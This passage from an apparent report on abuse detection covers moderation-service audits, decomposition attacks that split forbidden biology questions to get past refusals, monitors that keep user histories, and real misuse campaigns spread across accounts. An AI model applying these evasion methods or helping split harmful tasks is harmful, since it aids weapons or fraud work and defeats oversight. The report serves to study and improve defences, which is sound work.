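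The human-checked sample also adds uncertainty. If people checked 100 harmful and 100 harmless outputs, the 95% confidence interval by Lee and colleagues' method would run from 0% to about 20%. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from estimating the grader's false-positive rate, so the tester would do better to check more harmless outputs and fewer harmful ones. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot sample to decide how many of each to check.

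The correction also fails if the grader makes different errors on the checked sample than on the test. Suppose a second attack also has a true success rate of 10%, but produces garbled text, and the grader flags 40% of its harmless outputs. The measured rate is then 45%. Correcting it with the false-positive rate from the first attack gives 36%, more than three times the true figure. Each attack and each target model therefore needs its own human-checked sample, unless the tester can show that the grader's errors are the same for all of them.

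If a grader is very weak, no sample of practical size will make its corrected success rate reliable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable as its denominator, the share of harmful outputs flagged minus the share of harmless ones flagged, approaches zero. If a grader flags 57% of harmful outputs and 43% of harmless ones, the denominator is 0.14, and the formula magnifies any error in the measured rate about sevenfold. It would be better to have people label a random sample of the attack's outputs and estimate the success rate directly from those labels.

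### What testers should report

A published attack success rate should come with the grader's detection rate and false-positive rate on outputs from that attack, and the number of outputs that people checked. For attacks with many tries, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. If a third of flagged outputs are harmful and the errors are independent, one flagged output has a 33% chance of being harmful, and five have an 87% chance of including at least one that is. The errors may not be independent, so people should still read some of the outputs.

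Testers should also publish the policy that annotators applied and keep the individual labels, so that others can see where people disagreed. *DisaBench* (2026), which tests AI responses for harm to disabled people, shows how much the harm rate can depend on disputed cases. Annotators disagreed on 143 of 525 prompt-response pairs. The harm rate was 17.5% among the pairs on which they agreed, and 23.6% overall after another person settled the disputes. The overall rate would have been about 13% if that person had called every disputed pair safe, and 40% if they had called every one harmful.

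A tester can instead put disputed cases in a separate class. The tester then calculates the false-positive and detection rates only from cases with an agreed label, and separately reports the share of disputed cases that the classifier flags. People should identify the disputed cases before anyone runs the classifier. Otherwise, its developer could later relabel errors as disputed. The classifier's confidence cannot replace several human opinions. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) found that a model can be more confident on posts that people dispute, so an operator that sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers may leave out satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language.

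## Outside audits of commercial moderation services

Many websites rent an abuse classifier instead of building one. The site sends each post to a commercial service through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and gets back one or more scores. Customers often have only the maker's own figures to judge the service by, and those can be limited. Tuteliq, for example, screens messages for fraud and risks to children. *SITO* (2026), a commissioned test of the service, reports that the vendor's published evaluation covered a different version of the model, mostly used test sets written under the same direction as the training data, and gave no false-positive rate for harmless text. In an outside audit, people who don't work for the maker choose the content and count the errors.

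### How a black-box audit works

Auditors can see what they send and what the service returns, but not the model, its training data or, often, its version. They start by submitting large sets of posts that people have already labelled and counting the wrong flags and misses. They then sort the errors by the group each post mentions, to see whether the service treats, for example, posts about Muslims differently from posts about women.

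A gap between groups' results is ambiguous, because the test posts about one group may be harder to classify. Auditors can avoid this problem by changing only the group's name in a sentence. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) reports that "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36 and "Being Jewish is fun" 0.40, averaged over five services. The group's name must account for the difference, since nothing else changed. The comparison assumes that both sentences are equally innocent, which isn't always true. "Being white is fun" scored 0.33 and "Being Asian is fun" only 0.21, perhaps because racists are more likely to write the first.

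Auditors can also find which words led to a wrong verdict by hiding different combinations of words in a sentence and recording how the score changes. This takes many queries per sentence, and for two of the services, this part of the audit needed two weeks of continuous requests.

### Five services on the same posts

Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. They used four collections of English text, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless items. The table gives results for two of them, Civil Comments and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC). The comments in Civil Comments are long and the abuse is mostly open, while posts in SBIC often only imply prejudice.

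| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |

All five services missed more of the implied hate. Google missed the least on both sets, but only because it also flagged more than half of the harmless posts.

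Jigsaw reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective. The auditors measured 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, but between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets. Fomin's probes similarly lost accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. A customer whose users don't write like the commenters in Jigsaw's data should expect results closer to the lower figures.

The differences between groups were sometimes extreme. ToxiGen is a collection of sentences that a language model wrote, many of them prejudiced but free of slurs. Google's service flagged 385 of its 400 sentences about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. On the same collection, Microsoft's service had an area under the curve of 0.71 for sentences about women and 0.49, no better than guessing, for sentences about LGBTQIA+ people. On Civil Comments, by contrast, Amazon and Perspective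 scored at least 0.85 for every group. Most of the services also tended to miss hate aimed at disabled people.

### Words that name a group

For the word-swap test, Hartmann and colleagues built about 35,000 sentence pairs from 34 pairs of words, such as "gay" and "straight". Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every service, and "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24. Words for Asian and Latino people had little effect or lowered the score. The swaps affected OpenAI's service least.

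Skewed training data probably explains part of this. In HateXplain, one of the four collections, 85% of the posts containing a neutral group word were labelled as hate.

Google's service often wrongly flagged posts about Muslims, yet swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" made little difference to its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that other words common in such posts caused the errors. A word-swap test would not detect this, because it measures only the effect of the words it swaps.

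The researchers also read 928 wrong flags and 1,086 misses and sorted them by likely cause. Neutral mentions of a group made up from 6% (Perspective) to 27% (Microsoft) of the wrong flags. Replies that opposed hate made up 6% to 9%, and reclaimed slurs made up 0% to 10%, with the highest share in OpenAI's service. Implied hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the misses, and new or roundabout names for a group accounted for another 8% to 15%.

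These are shares of each service's errors, so they depend on what the collections contained. If few posts in a collection oppose hate, a service could flag them all and they would still be a small share of its errors. HateCheck, which has a fixed number of cases for each behaviour, is better suited to measuring how often a service flags counter-speech. The readers also disagreed with some of the original labels. They judged that 2% to 13% of the posts counted as wrongly flagged had been flagged correctly, and that 7% to 12% of the posts counted as missed abuse were harmless.

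### Whether newer systems do better

Google's model dated from August 2023 and OpenAI's from March 2023. The makers of the other three services gave no dates. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) later tested OpenAI's newer moderation service, three guard models and four general-purpose models, but only on reclaimed slurs. It used the 300 posts from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, whose annotators had often disagreed about slurs reclaimed by their own communities.

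None of the systems agreed reliably with the annotators, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Systems built for moderation had no clear advantage over general-purpose models. When Chance and Chang added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the models' explanations changed more than their verdicts. This suggests that operators may not be able to fix such errors by rewriting the policy.

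The test may make the systems look worse than they are, for two reasons. When annotators disagreed, no classifier could match all of them. Chance and Chang also counted any flag from a guard model as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, although a guard model may flag a post for another reason, such as a threat. Most of the models date from 2024, so the test is weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

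### Twitch's AutoMod

Twitch, a live-streaming site, offers streamers a tool called AutoMod that holds suspicious chat messages until a moderator approves or rejects them. More than 80% of channels use it, according to Digiday's *As platform moderation standards vary, creators eye Twitch as a safe haven*. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) audited the tool on the live site. The researchers set up streams with no other viewers and ran three bots: one to post messages, one to record what a viewer would see, and one to record what AutoMod held back and why. Twitch kept banning the bots, so the researchers needed about 30 accounts.

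They posted more than 107,000 comments from four collections, with the hate filters at their strictest setting.

| Collection | Hateful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod missed 94% of the hateful messages in the Implicit Hate Corpus. On the DynaHate messages, which people wrote to fool classifiers, it flagged hateful and harmless messages equally often, so it did no better than chance.

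The researchers tested what AutoMod reacts to by taking 110 hateful messages that it had missed, none containing a slur, and replacing the name of the group with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. They also had GPT-4o write harmless sentences using 20 sensitive words and phrases, for example to educate people or express pride. Twitch's rules allow such uses when the intent is clear, but AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Like results from other sets of harmless messages that resemble abuse, these figures don't reliably show how often AutoMod wrongly blocks ordinary chat. Together, the two tests are good evidence that a sensitive word is usually enough for AutoMod to block a message, whatever the context.

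Auditing the live site also revealed a part of the system that Twitch had not documented and that a laboratory test of the classifier alone would have missed. Some messages reached neither viewers nor AutoMod's queue, apparently because an earlier filter had removed them for containing certain slurs. With AutoMod's race and religion filter off, this earlier filter accounted for 37.4% of the hate against Black people that the system caught, but only 6.1% for Jewish people and 8.6% for Muslims. A word list protects a group better if it covers more of the slurs used against that group.

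The audit provides little direct evidence about LLM-based classifiers. Twitch says only that AutoMod uses machine learning, and the tool launched in December 2016, before today's chatbots (SiliconANGLE, *Amazon’s Twitch chat gets nicer with AI-powered moderation*, 2016). Twitch may have replaced the model since then, but the tool behaves much like a keyword filter. Shukla and colleagues also had seven language models judge a balanced sample of 10,000 messages using Twitch's written rules. These models clearly outperformed AutoMod without any special training, so an LLM judge could catch much of what AutoMod misses.

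### Seven systems, the same sentences

In the audits by Hartmann et al. and Shukla et al., the posts about different groups came from existing collections and were never fully comparable. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, assembled their test sentences from parts. Each hateful sentence combines "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase and, in most cases, a call to exclude or harm the group. Every group therefore appears in the same 7,668 sentences. Positive and neutral sentences bring the total to more than 1.3 million. Fasching and Lelkes ran the full set through the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective, and four general-purpose models acting as LLM judges: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

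The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. That gap is hard to interpret because scores mean different things in different systems. OpenAI's service appears to flag sentences that score about 0.40 or higher, and Mistral's those that score about 0.63 or higher, so OpenAI's would flag a sentence that scored 0.5 but Mistral's would not.

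Comparing groups within each system avoids this problem. OpenAI's service gave hostile sentences an average score of 0.814 when they were about Christians and 0.417 when the same sentences were about "woke people". For GPT-4o, the averages were much closer, at 0.588 and 0.464. A platform that switched from one system to the other would change which groups it protects, even if the total number of flags stayed the same.

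Some of these differences reflect policy more than error. Rules against hate speech usually cover religion and often leave out political views. The seven systems agreed more closely about race, gender and sexual orientation than about education, class or shared interests. Fasching and Lelkes gave the LLM judges no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see each model's default. An operator would normally supply a policy, which might make the judges agree more.

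The researchers also asked each LLM judge for a score and a verdict, and estimated the score at which its verdict changed from pass to flag. This threshold varied by group. For Mistral Large it was about 0.4 for Christians and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people, so the model seems to have required a higher score to flag a sentence with a slur. Such differences don't necessarily indicate a double standard, though. For some slurs, Claude and GPT-4o had an estimated threshold of almost zero because they flagged nearly every sentence, leaving too few passes to locate the threshold.

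The positive sentences produced the sharpest disagreements. When a sentence praised Black people but used a severe slur for them, Claude gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's service gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142. For praise of members of the Ku Klux Klan, Mistral's service gave more than 0.99 and OpenAI's gave 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes treat high scores for praise of such groups as false positives, but many platforms ban praise of hate groups and would count the low score as the mistake. The study has no human ratings to settle such cases. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the researchers are now comparing the systems' scores with people's judgements.

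### Dialects and other languages

The evidence on dialect is limited. Hartmann and colleagues attributed 1% to 7% of each service's wrong flags to dialect, mainly African American English, but this is again a share of errors, not a false-positive rate for people who write in the dialect. To measure that rate, an auditor would need the same harmless messages in the dialect and in standard English, written or checked by speakers of both. Chance and Chang's poor results on language reclaimed in Black communities also suggest that dialect contributes to wrong flags, but they concern a single slur.

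The audits of the five services, of AutoMod and of the seven systems all used English. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) compared openly available classifiers and Perspective on tweets in several languages and kept the best one for each. Even these did particularly badly on non-European languages, while results in several other European languages were better than in English. A service can also overrate toxicity in another language. Hartmann and colleagues cite Nogara and colleagues (2025), who showed that Perspective rates German text as more toxic.

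In every language, automatic removal would have either taken down a lot of harmless content or left up much of the hate. The classifiers were more useful for ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so a reviewer who read only those would find hate about 16 times as often as one who read tweets at random.

### From the service to the platform

An auditor has to choose a threshold, and the customer may choose a different one. On ToxiGen, Amazon's service classified 70.4% of sentences correctly and Perspective 61.6%, but Perspective had the larger area under the ROC curve, 0.83 against 0.79. At the threshold used in the audit, Perspective flagged 1.2% of the harmless sentences and missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. A customer willing to accept more wrong flags could lower the threshold and might do better with Perspective than with Amazon. Hartmann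 and colleagues found that Perspective's makers offered guidance on thresholds, while most of the other companies gave customers little help in choosing one. On Twitch, moving from the weakest active filter to the strictest raised the share of hate caught in the Implicit Hate Corpus only from 5.3% to 6.4%.

A human moderator on Twitch can release a message that AutoMod wrongly held, but can't use the queue to catch hate that AutoMod never holds. Reviewers are also scarce. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* estimates that, with the best public classifiers and the staff numbers platforms report, moderation would prevent an average of 24.5% of users' exposure to hate across six languages.

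A platform may also run a different system from the one an auditor tests through the API. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini in October 2025, through both the API and the public website. GPT-4o, used as a grader, classified 18% of each model's website replies as restricted, compared with 13% of ChatGPT's API replies and 9% of Gemini's. A small trained classifier, used as a second grader, classified 82% of all website replies and 58% of all API replies as restricted. The websites were stricter according to both graders, but the two graders' rates differ greatly for both channels. The study measured chatbots' replies rather than a moderation service's labels, so it shows only that an API can be a poor stand-in for the product people use.

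Most audits submit messages one at a time. Shukla and colleagues tried once to test whether AutoMod uses the rest of the conversation. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages, and the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless ones. But the harmless messages were unrelated to the hateful ones, so even a classifier that reads whole conversations would probably have produced the same results. A better test would use messages whose meaning depends on what came before, like the courteous threat from the woman's ex. Help Net Security's *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words* reports on an outside audit which suggests that Roblox's chat moderation also assesses messages singly, taking little account of what a user did earlier.

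Finally, a service can change without notice. Hartmann and colleagues ran their first two experiments in spring 2024 and got consistent results when they repeated them that summer, but several of the companies do not publish version numbers or updates that customers could use to decide when to test again. Perspective is being retired, and platforms that relied on it are moving to LLM-based systems, to which results for Perspective do not apply. A customer can detect these changes by keeping a private set of labelled posts from its own site, sending them to the service at regular intervals, and checking whether the error rates have changed.

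## Abuse spread over many messages or accounts

Testing a classifier one message at a time cannot reveal how it handles abuse spread over many messages, none of which breaks a rule. Glukhov and colleagues' argument about harmless parts shows that such abuse is possible in principle. Two benchmarks and several real campaigns give some idea of how much it matters in practice.

### A fraud made of office work

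Suppose a man bills elderly homeowners for roof repairs he never did. Over a month, he asks an AI assistant to tidy an invoice template, sort addresses by postcode, write polite payment reminders, and shorten his replies to customers who say that nobody came. A classifier that reads each request alone should pass them all, because honest businesses send the same ones, but it will then miss the fraud.

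Over the whole month, however, dozens of customers say that nobody came, yet the man never asks about materials, dates or workers. A monitor that keeps a history can combine these signs. Suppose one user in 10,000 is a fraudster, and a fraudster is 1.5 times as likely as an honest user to make each request. A single request raises the probability of fraud only to 1.5 in 10,000. Twenty independent requests multiply the odds by 1.5^20, or about 3,300, which raises the probability to about 25%.

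A bookkeeper who chases unpaid bills for an honest but disorganised roofing firm might send the same requests as the fraudster. Her colleagues order materials and schedule the work in other software, and customers complain to her whenever the firm's records are wrong. Her twenty requests all follow from her job, so a monitor that multiplied the odds as if each request were independent evidence would suspect her as much as the fraudster. To tell them apart, the operator would need a fact from outside the conversation, such as whether the firm has ever bought roof tiles.

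Real abuse poses the same problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and "less obviously non-native". Many people who work in a second language ask for the same help.

### Measuring how much an abuser gains

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured both how much an AI model helps this kind of abuser and how easily a monitor could notice. Their abuser has a weak model without safeguards and a strong one that refuses harmful requests. In a decomposition attack, the abuser splits a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions for the strong model, and the weak model combines the answers. The researchers define the abuser's gain, which they call uplift, as:

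uplift = share of tasks solved with the strong model's help − share solved by the weak model alone

Existing questions were unsuitable because models answered them freely. Two versions of Claude answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a standard set about hazardous knowledge, so nobody would need to disguise those. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into 4,800 more dangerous ones, then applied three filters:

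- three capable models that were willing to answer had to agree on the answer, which left 4,042 questions
- a version of Claude Sonnet had to refuse the question, which left 1,227
- weaker models had to get it wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 questions about biology

They also kept some cybersecurity questions, but the results below concern biology. They treated an answer as correct if the three models agreed on it, so an error that all three shared would count as the right answer. The table gives the share of the 50 questions answered correctly, with at most twelve calls to the strong model per question.

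| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak tested | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting the task helped most with the models that refused most often. When a model would answer a question directly, splitting the question made the answers worse, so the gain came from avoiding refusals.

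The last column overstates the uplift because the questions are multiple choice and the weak model alone did about as well as random guessing. If the rewritten questions kept WMDP's four options, guessing would score 25%, and GPT-5's help would have added about 25 percentage points. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts, so many of them still looked suspicious. An operator might have noticed this abuser just by counting refusals per user.

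### Remembering the worst messages

Brown and colleagues tested detection by labelling the parts of refused questions as harmful and the parts of ordinary WMDP questions as harmless. Both kinds concern hazardous science, so the harmless parts resemble abuse but are legitimate. Llama Guard 3, reading one prompt at a time, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.60 on the split questions, little better than guessing, and 0.71 on jailbreaks. After training on a fifth of the examples, it reached 0.76 on the split questions and 0.89 on jailbreaks.

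The researchers then tried to classify users instead of prompts. A monitor that read only a user's most recent messages worked when about half of them were harmful. It failed when the abuser sent many harmless messages, which pushed the harmful ones out of the monitor's view. A better monitor kept up to 30 of the user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and used a language model to judge whether together they suggested misuse. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the area rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the much smaller Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. A history seems to help only if the model can relate the prompts to one another, so current models, which are far stronger than Llama 3, may gain more from it.

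An area under the ROC curve of 0.86 is still too low for automatic blocking. If the scores of harmful and harmless users formed two bell curves of equal width, this monitor would catch about 21% of abusers at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with about 6% for an area of 0.71. Mixing in harmless prompts still raised the false-positive rate considerably for every monitor tested.

The users were also artificial. Each history consisted of 10 to 400 sampled prompts, so it lacked the continuity of a real project. That continuity might help a monitor recognise a weapons programme, but it might equally lead the monitor to mistake a doctoral thesis for one.

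### Acting in time

An AI agent can send emails and move files, so even a correct flag may come too late. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, therefore measured both whether and when monitors flag abuse. They model a session as a sequence of messages, each with a sender, a recipient and content. The agent exchanges messages with the user, with software tools and with outside parties, any of whom may be hostile. The monitor's design specifies what it observes, when it gives a score and how it calculates that score.

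The abuse can come from a user who splits up a harmful task or from a prompt injection hidden in a tool's output. In both cases, Pramod and colleagues look for the harm in the agent's actions. Their "harm window" opens when the agent first commits to a harmful act and closes when it takes the step that carries out the abuser's goal. In one example, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, says at message 25 that it will send it, and carries out the final theft of data at message 68. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first flag falls between messages 25 and 68.

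The benchmark has about 6,200 sessions, including 582 harmful tasks, each split into between three and thirteen requests, and 583 harmless counterparts. A harder version of the harmful tasks inserts an unrelated harmless request into about half of the gaps between harmful ones. A typical task has seven requests, so it gains only about three harmless ones, while a patient abuser could send hundreds. Even so, Chen and colleagues (2025), who created the original tasks, had found that mixing in harmless requests made abuse harder to recognise.

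The table shows results for monitors built on Google's Gemma 4, each allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless sessions.

| How the monitor works | Split tasks caught | Split tasks caught in the harm window | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's current message | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% |
| Reads the history and judges the tasks as a whole | 95.6% | 16.6% | No usable threshold |
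| Reads the history and judges the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% |
| Extracts passages from the history and scores only those | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% |

Giving the monitor a history raised detection of split tasks from 78% to about 95%. A monitor that reads one message at a time could catch 78% of them only if many contained a step that looks harmful by itself, as the phishing email does. The roofing fraud has no such step. The benchmark may therefore understate how much a history helps against the best-disguised abuse.

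The false-positive rate on injections never fell below 63% for the monitor that judged the tasks as a whole. The harmless sessions in that test also contain a malicious instruction, but the agent refuses it. A monitor can distinguish the two kinds of session by checking the agent's actions, but it will flag both if it relies on the presence of the instruction.

Nearly all the badly timed flags on split tasks came too early. The researchers examined 21 of them, and most were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. These flags count as failures even though stopping early still prevents the abuse. The evidence at that stage is thin, and a human reviewer might see only someone drafting an email. The timing figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose thresholds on the test data. With thresholds chosen on separate data, Gemma's timing results on split tasks fell by about 12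 percentage points on average.

Another test used sessions in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these sessions. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. An operator trying to identify abusive users could reasonably count many of the flags as correct.

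A false-positive rate of 10% would overwhelm most operators. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, even a monitor that caught 95% of the abuse would produce about 105 wrong flags for each correct one. The benchmark is also synthetic. A single Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results, and the attackers do not adapt to the monitor.

### Campaigns that companies have found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a real case similar to the roofing fraud. A purchasing manager in Russia had Claude write requests for quotes, draft tender documents and look up suppliers, mostly for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic says each request seemed ordinary. But the manager also used Claude to write briefings for a director that openly described ways around European trade controls. Anyone who read the briefings alongside the orders could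 see what the orders were for. Anthropic does not say whether it first noticed the account because of the briefings, or how long the account had been active.

In another case, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the supposed singles. Over two weeks in April 2026, at least 25,000 real people chatted with more than 4,700 fake profiles and paid to continue. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic says no single conversation showed the deception or the payments. The studio accessed Claude through a network of resellers. Anthropic says it often stops accounts on such networks by looking for signs of account abuse instead of reading conversations.

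OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian influence campaign in Latin America built around a fake research centre. Most of the campaign's ChatGPT use would have looked like office work. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly wrote reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) adds that much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. A classifier looking for propaganda would have found little in the ChatGPT use or the centre's publications, but the reports to the superior described the operation. The operators claimed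 to have carried out one deception in May 2026, so the campaign had been running for at least four months when OpenAI announced the bans.

Abusers also divide their work among accounts, which defeats a monitor that keeps a separate history for each. One Iranian group used free Claude accounts registered to 16 organisations and split spyware development into innocent-looking web projects. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the group broke requests into fragments.

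The largest such campaigns aim at distillation, training a rival model on another model's answers. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to one attempt. Anthropic says a campaign by Alibaba reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. It also says that Alibaba quickly switched to another pool of accounts when Anthropic banned one. To stop such campaigns, an operator has to find what the accounts have in common.

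### Anthropic's biology cases

The same Anthropic report includes five cases of research that could help someone develop biological weapons. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The text presented the work as civilian, but a military institute was to carry it out, and this combination led Anthropic to investigate further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts the same month, but the platform's operator returned within days.

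In this case, one message was enough to start the investigation, and investigators identified who was behind it from the wider history. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu in mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models had limited the researcher to its weakest models, where Anthropic estimates Claude provided mainly clerical help.

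The classifiers did not stop the other three projects. A reseller's customer had Claude write an entire grant application in about an hour. It concerned the family of viruses that includes smallpox, but no classifier blocked it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two projects on venoms and toxins also went largely unhindered because the classifier targets known weapons that a novice might copy. In one, the researcher told Claude to keep the toxin descriptions vague in official progress reports. That is suspicious, but a scientist protecting unpublished work might do the same.

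Anthropic says it does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it banned the researchers in the toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported regions, so these cases should not be described as five foiled weapons programmes. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A monitor that treated a suspect institution as proof of abuse would be wrong most of the time. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's judgement because the company did not name the researchers or institutions, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

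### The campaigns nobody found

A company can report only the abuse it discovers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four ways it finds cases: detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Anthropic also publishes only the most notable and novel of these cases, and says they are not typical.

This can badly distort the picture of how abusers behave. Suppose there are 100 campaigns, 60 by careless people who write down what they are doing and 40 by careful people who don't. If the company finds half of the careless campaigns and one in twenty of the careful ones, it will have 30 careless cases and two careful ones. Readers would conclude that 94% of abusers write down what they are doing, when the true figure is 60%. The Russian purchasing manager's briefings may be more typical of abusers who get caught than of abusers in general.

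The average time to discovery among reported cases is also too short, because it excludes campaigns that nobody has noticed, even if they have run for two years. Case reports cannot provide a detection rate either, because nobody knows how many campaigns there were.

A company could estimate part of the abuse it misses by comparing its own detections with reports from intelligence partners. If partners report 20 campaigns and the company's tools had already flagged five of them, the tools detect about 25% of such campaigns, provided that the partners don't mainly find the ones that are easiest or hardest for the tools to spot. The company could also pay testers to run mock campaigns from ordinary accounts without warning the staff who monitor those accounts.

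### What keeping a history costs

An operator has to keep messages, or at least some record of them, to judge them together. Some customers pay for a service that stores nothing, sometimes because their work is confidential. The platform behind the chikungunya application used such a service to hide its content from Anthropic. Anthropic concludes that providing powerful biology tools safely will require retaining data and checking users and their institutions. Its cases support this, but retaining data would also remove a protection that honest customers chose.

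The monitor by Brown and colleagues needs to store only 30 messages per user, far less than a full history. But the messages that look most suspicious to a classifier may also be the most private, such as questions about an overdose or an assault. A history can also include messages from people who never chose the service. For example, Anthropic says that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, including one engineer's working passwords.

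Keeping a history also creates new ways to flag a legitimate user. Suppose 1% of a harmless person's messages look suspicious. After 400 messages, the most that Brown and colleagues tested, about four of the 30 stored messages would look suspicious. After 3,000, all 30 would, and the model would receive none of the other 2,970. A heavy user would look worse every month without any change in behaviour. Giving the model the total number of messages might help. Deleting old messages might too, although an abuser could then wait for theirs to be deleted.

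An account's history can include more than one person's activity. A French-speaking hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, so the abuse appeared in the key owners' records, mixed with their own traffic. The reseller account behind the smallpox-family application served more than a dozen unrelated customers, and a monitor that assessed the account as a whole would have assessed them together.

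Linking accounts can catch a campaign split across them, but a mistaken link can get someone punished for what a stranger did. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group in Russia that was developing attack drones, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. A monitor that read those eight separately would have had no reason to flag them, even if the links were correct. But if any link was wrong, an innocent freelancer would have found little in the account's own history to explain the ban. Grouping similar messages from different users, as Sabolić and colleagues' defence did, has the same drawback.

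Brown and colleagues suggest stronger identity or payment checks, which would make it harder to keep opening new accounts but would also exclude some honest people who lack the right documents or have good reason to remain anonymous. Even with these checks, one company would see only part of an abuser's activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that abusers rarely stay on one platform and sometimes use several AI models. The chikungunya platform, for example, sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Companies already tell each other about campaigns they have found, but to detect a campaign spread across several companies, they would have to pool users' messages before they knew that anyone had done anything wrong.

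## What deployed systems reveal about wrongly flagged users

Some of the people wrongly flagged by a deployed abuse classifier complain, appeal or publish what happened, and the operator may release its own figures. Claude Fable 5 produced a lot of this evidence in 2026 because Anthropic launched it with classifiers that the company knew would block many legitimate requests, then revised them several times.

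### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was open to everyone and had strict classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and went only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. When one of Fable's classifiers fired, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was notified. Most biology and chemistry questions went to Opus this way. Anthropic reported that the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions.

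A rate per session can't be compared with a rate per exchange, such as the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's earlier system. If a session has 50 exchanges, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a classifier, 4.9% of sessions will contain at least one flag. The average also doesn't show which users get flagged. If biologists and security staff accounted for 3% of sessions and the classifiers flagged all of those sessions, the overall rate could still be below 5%.

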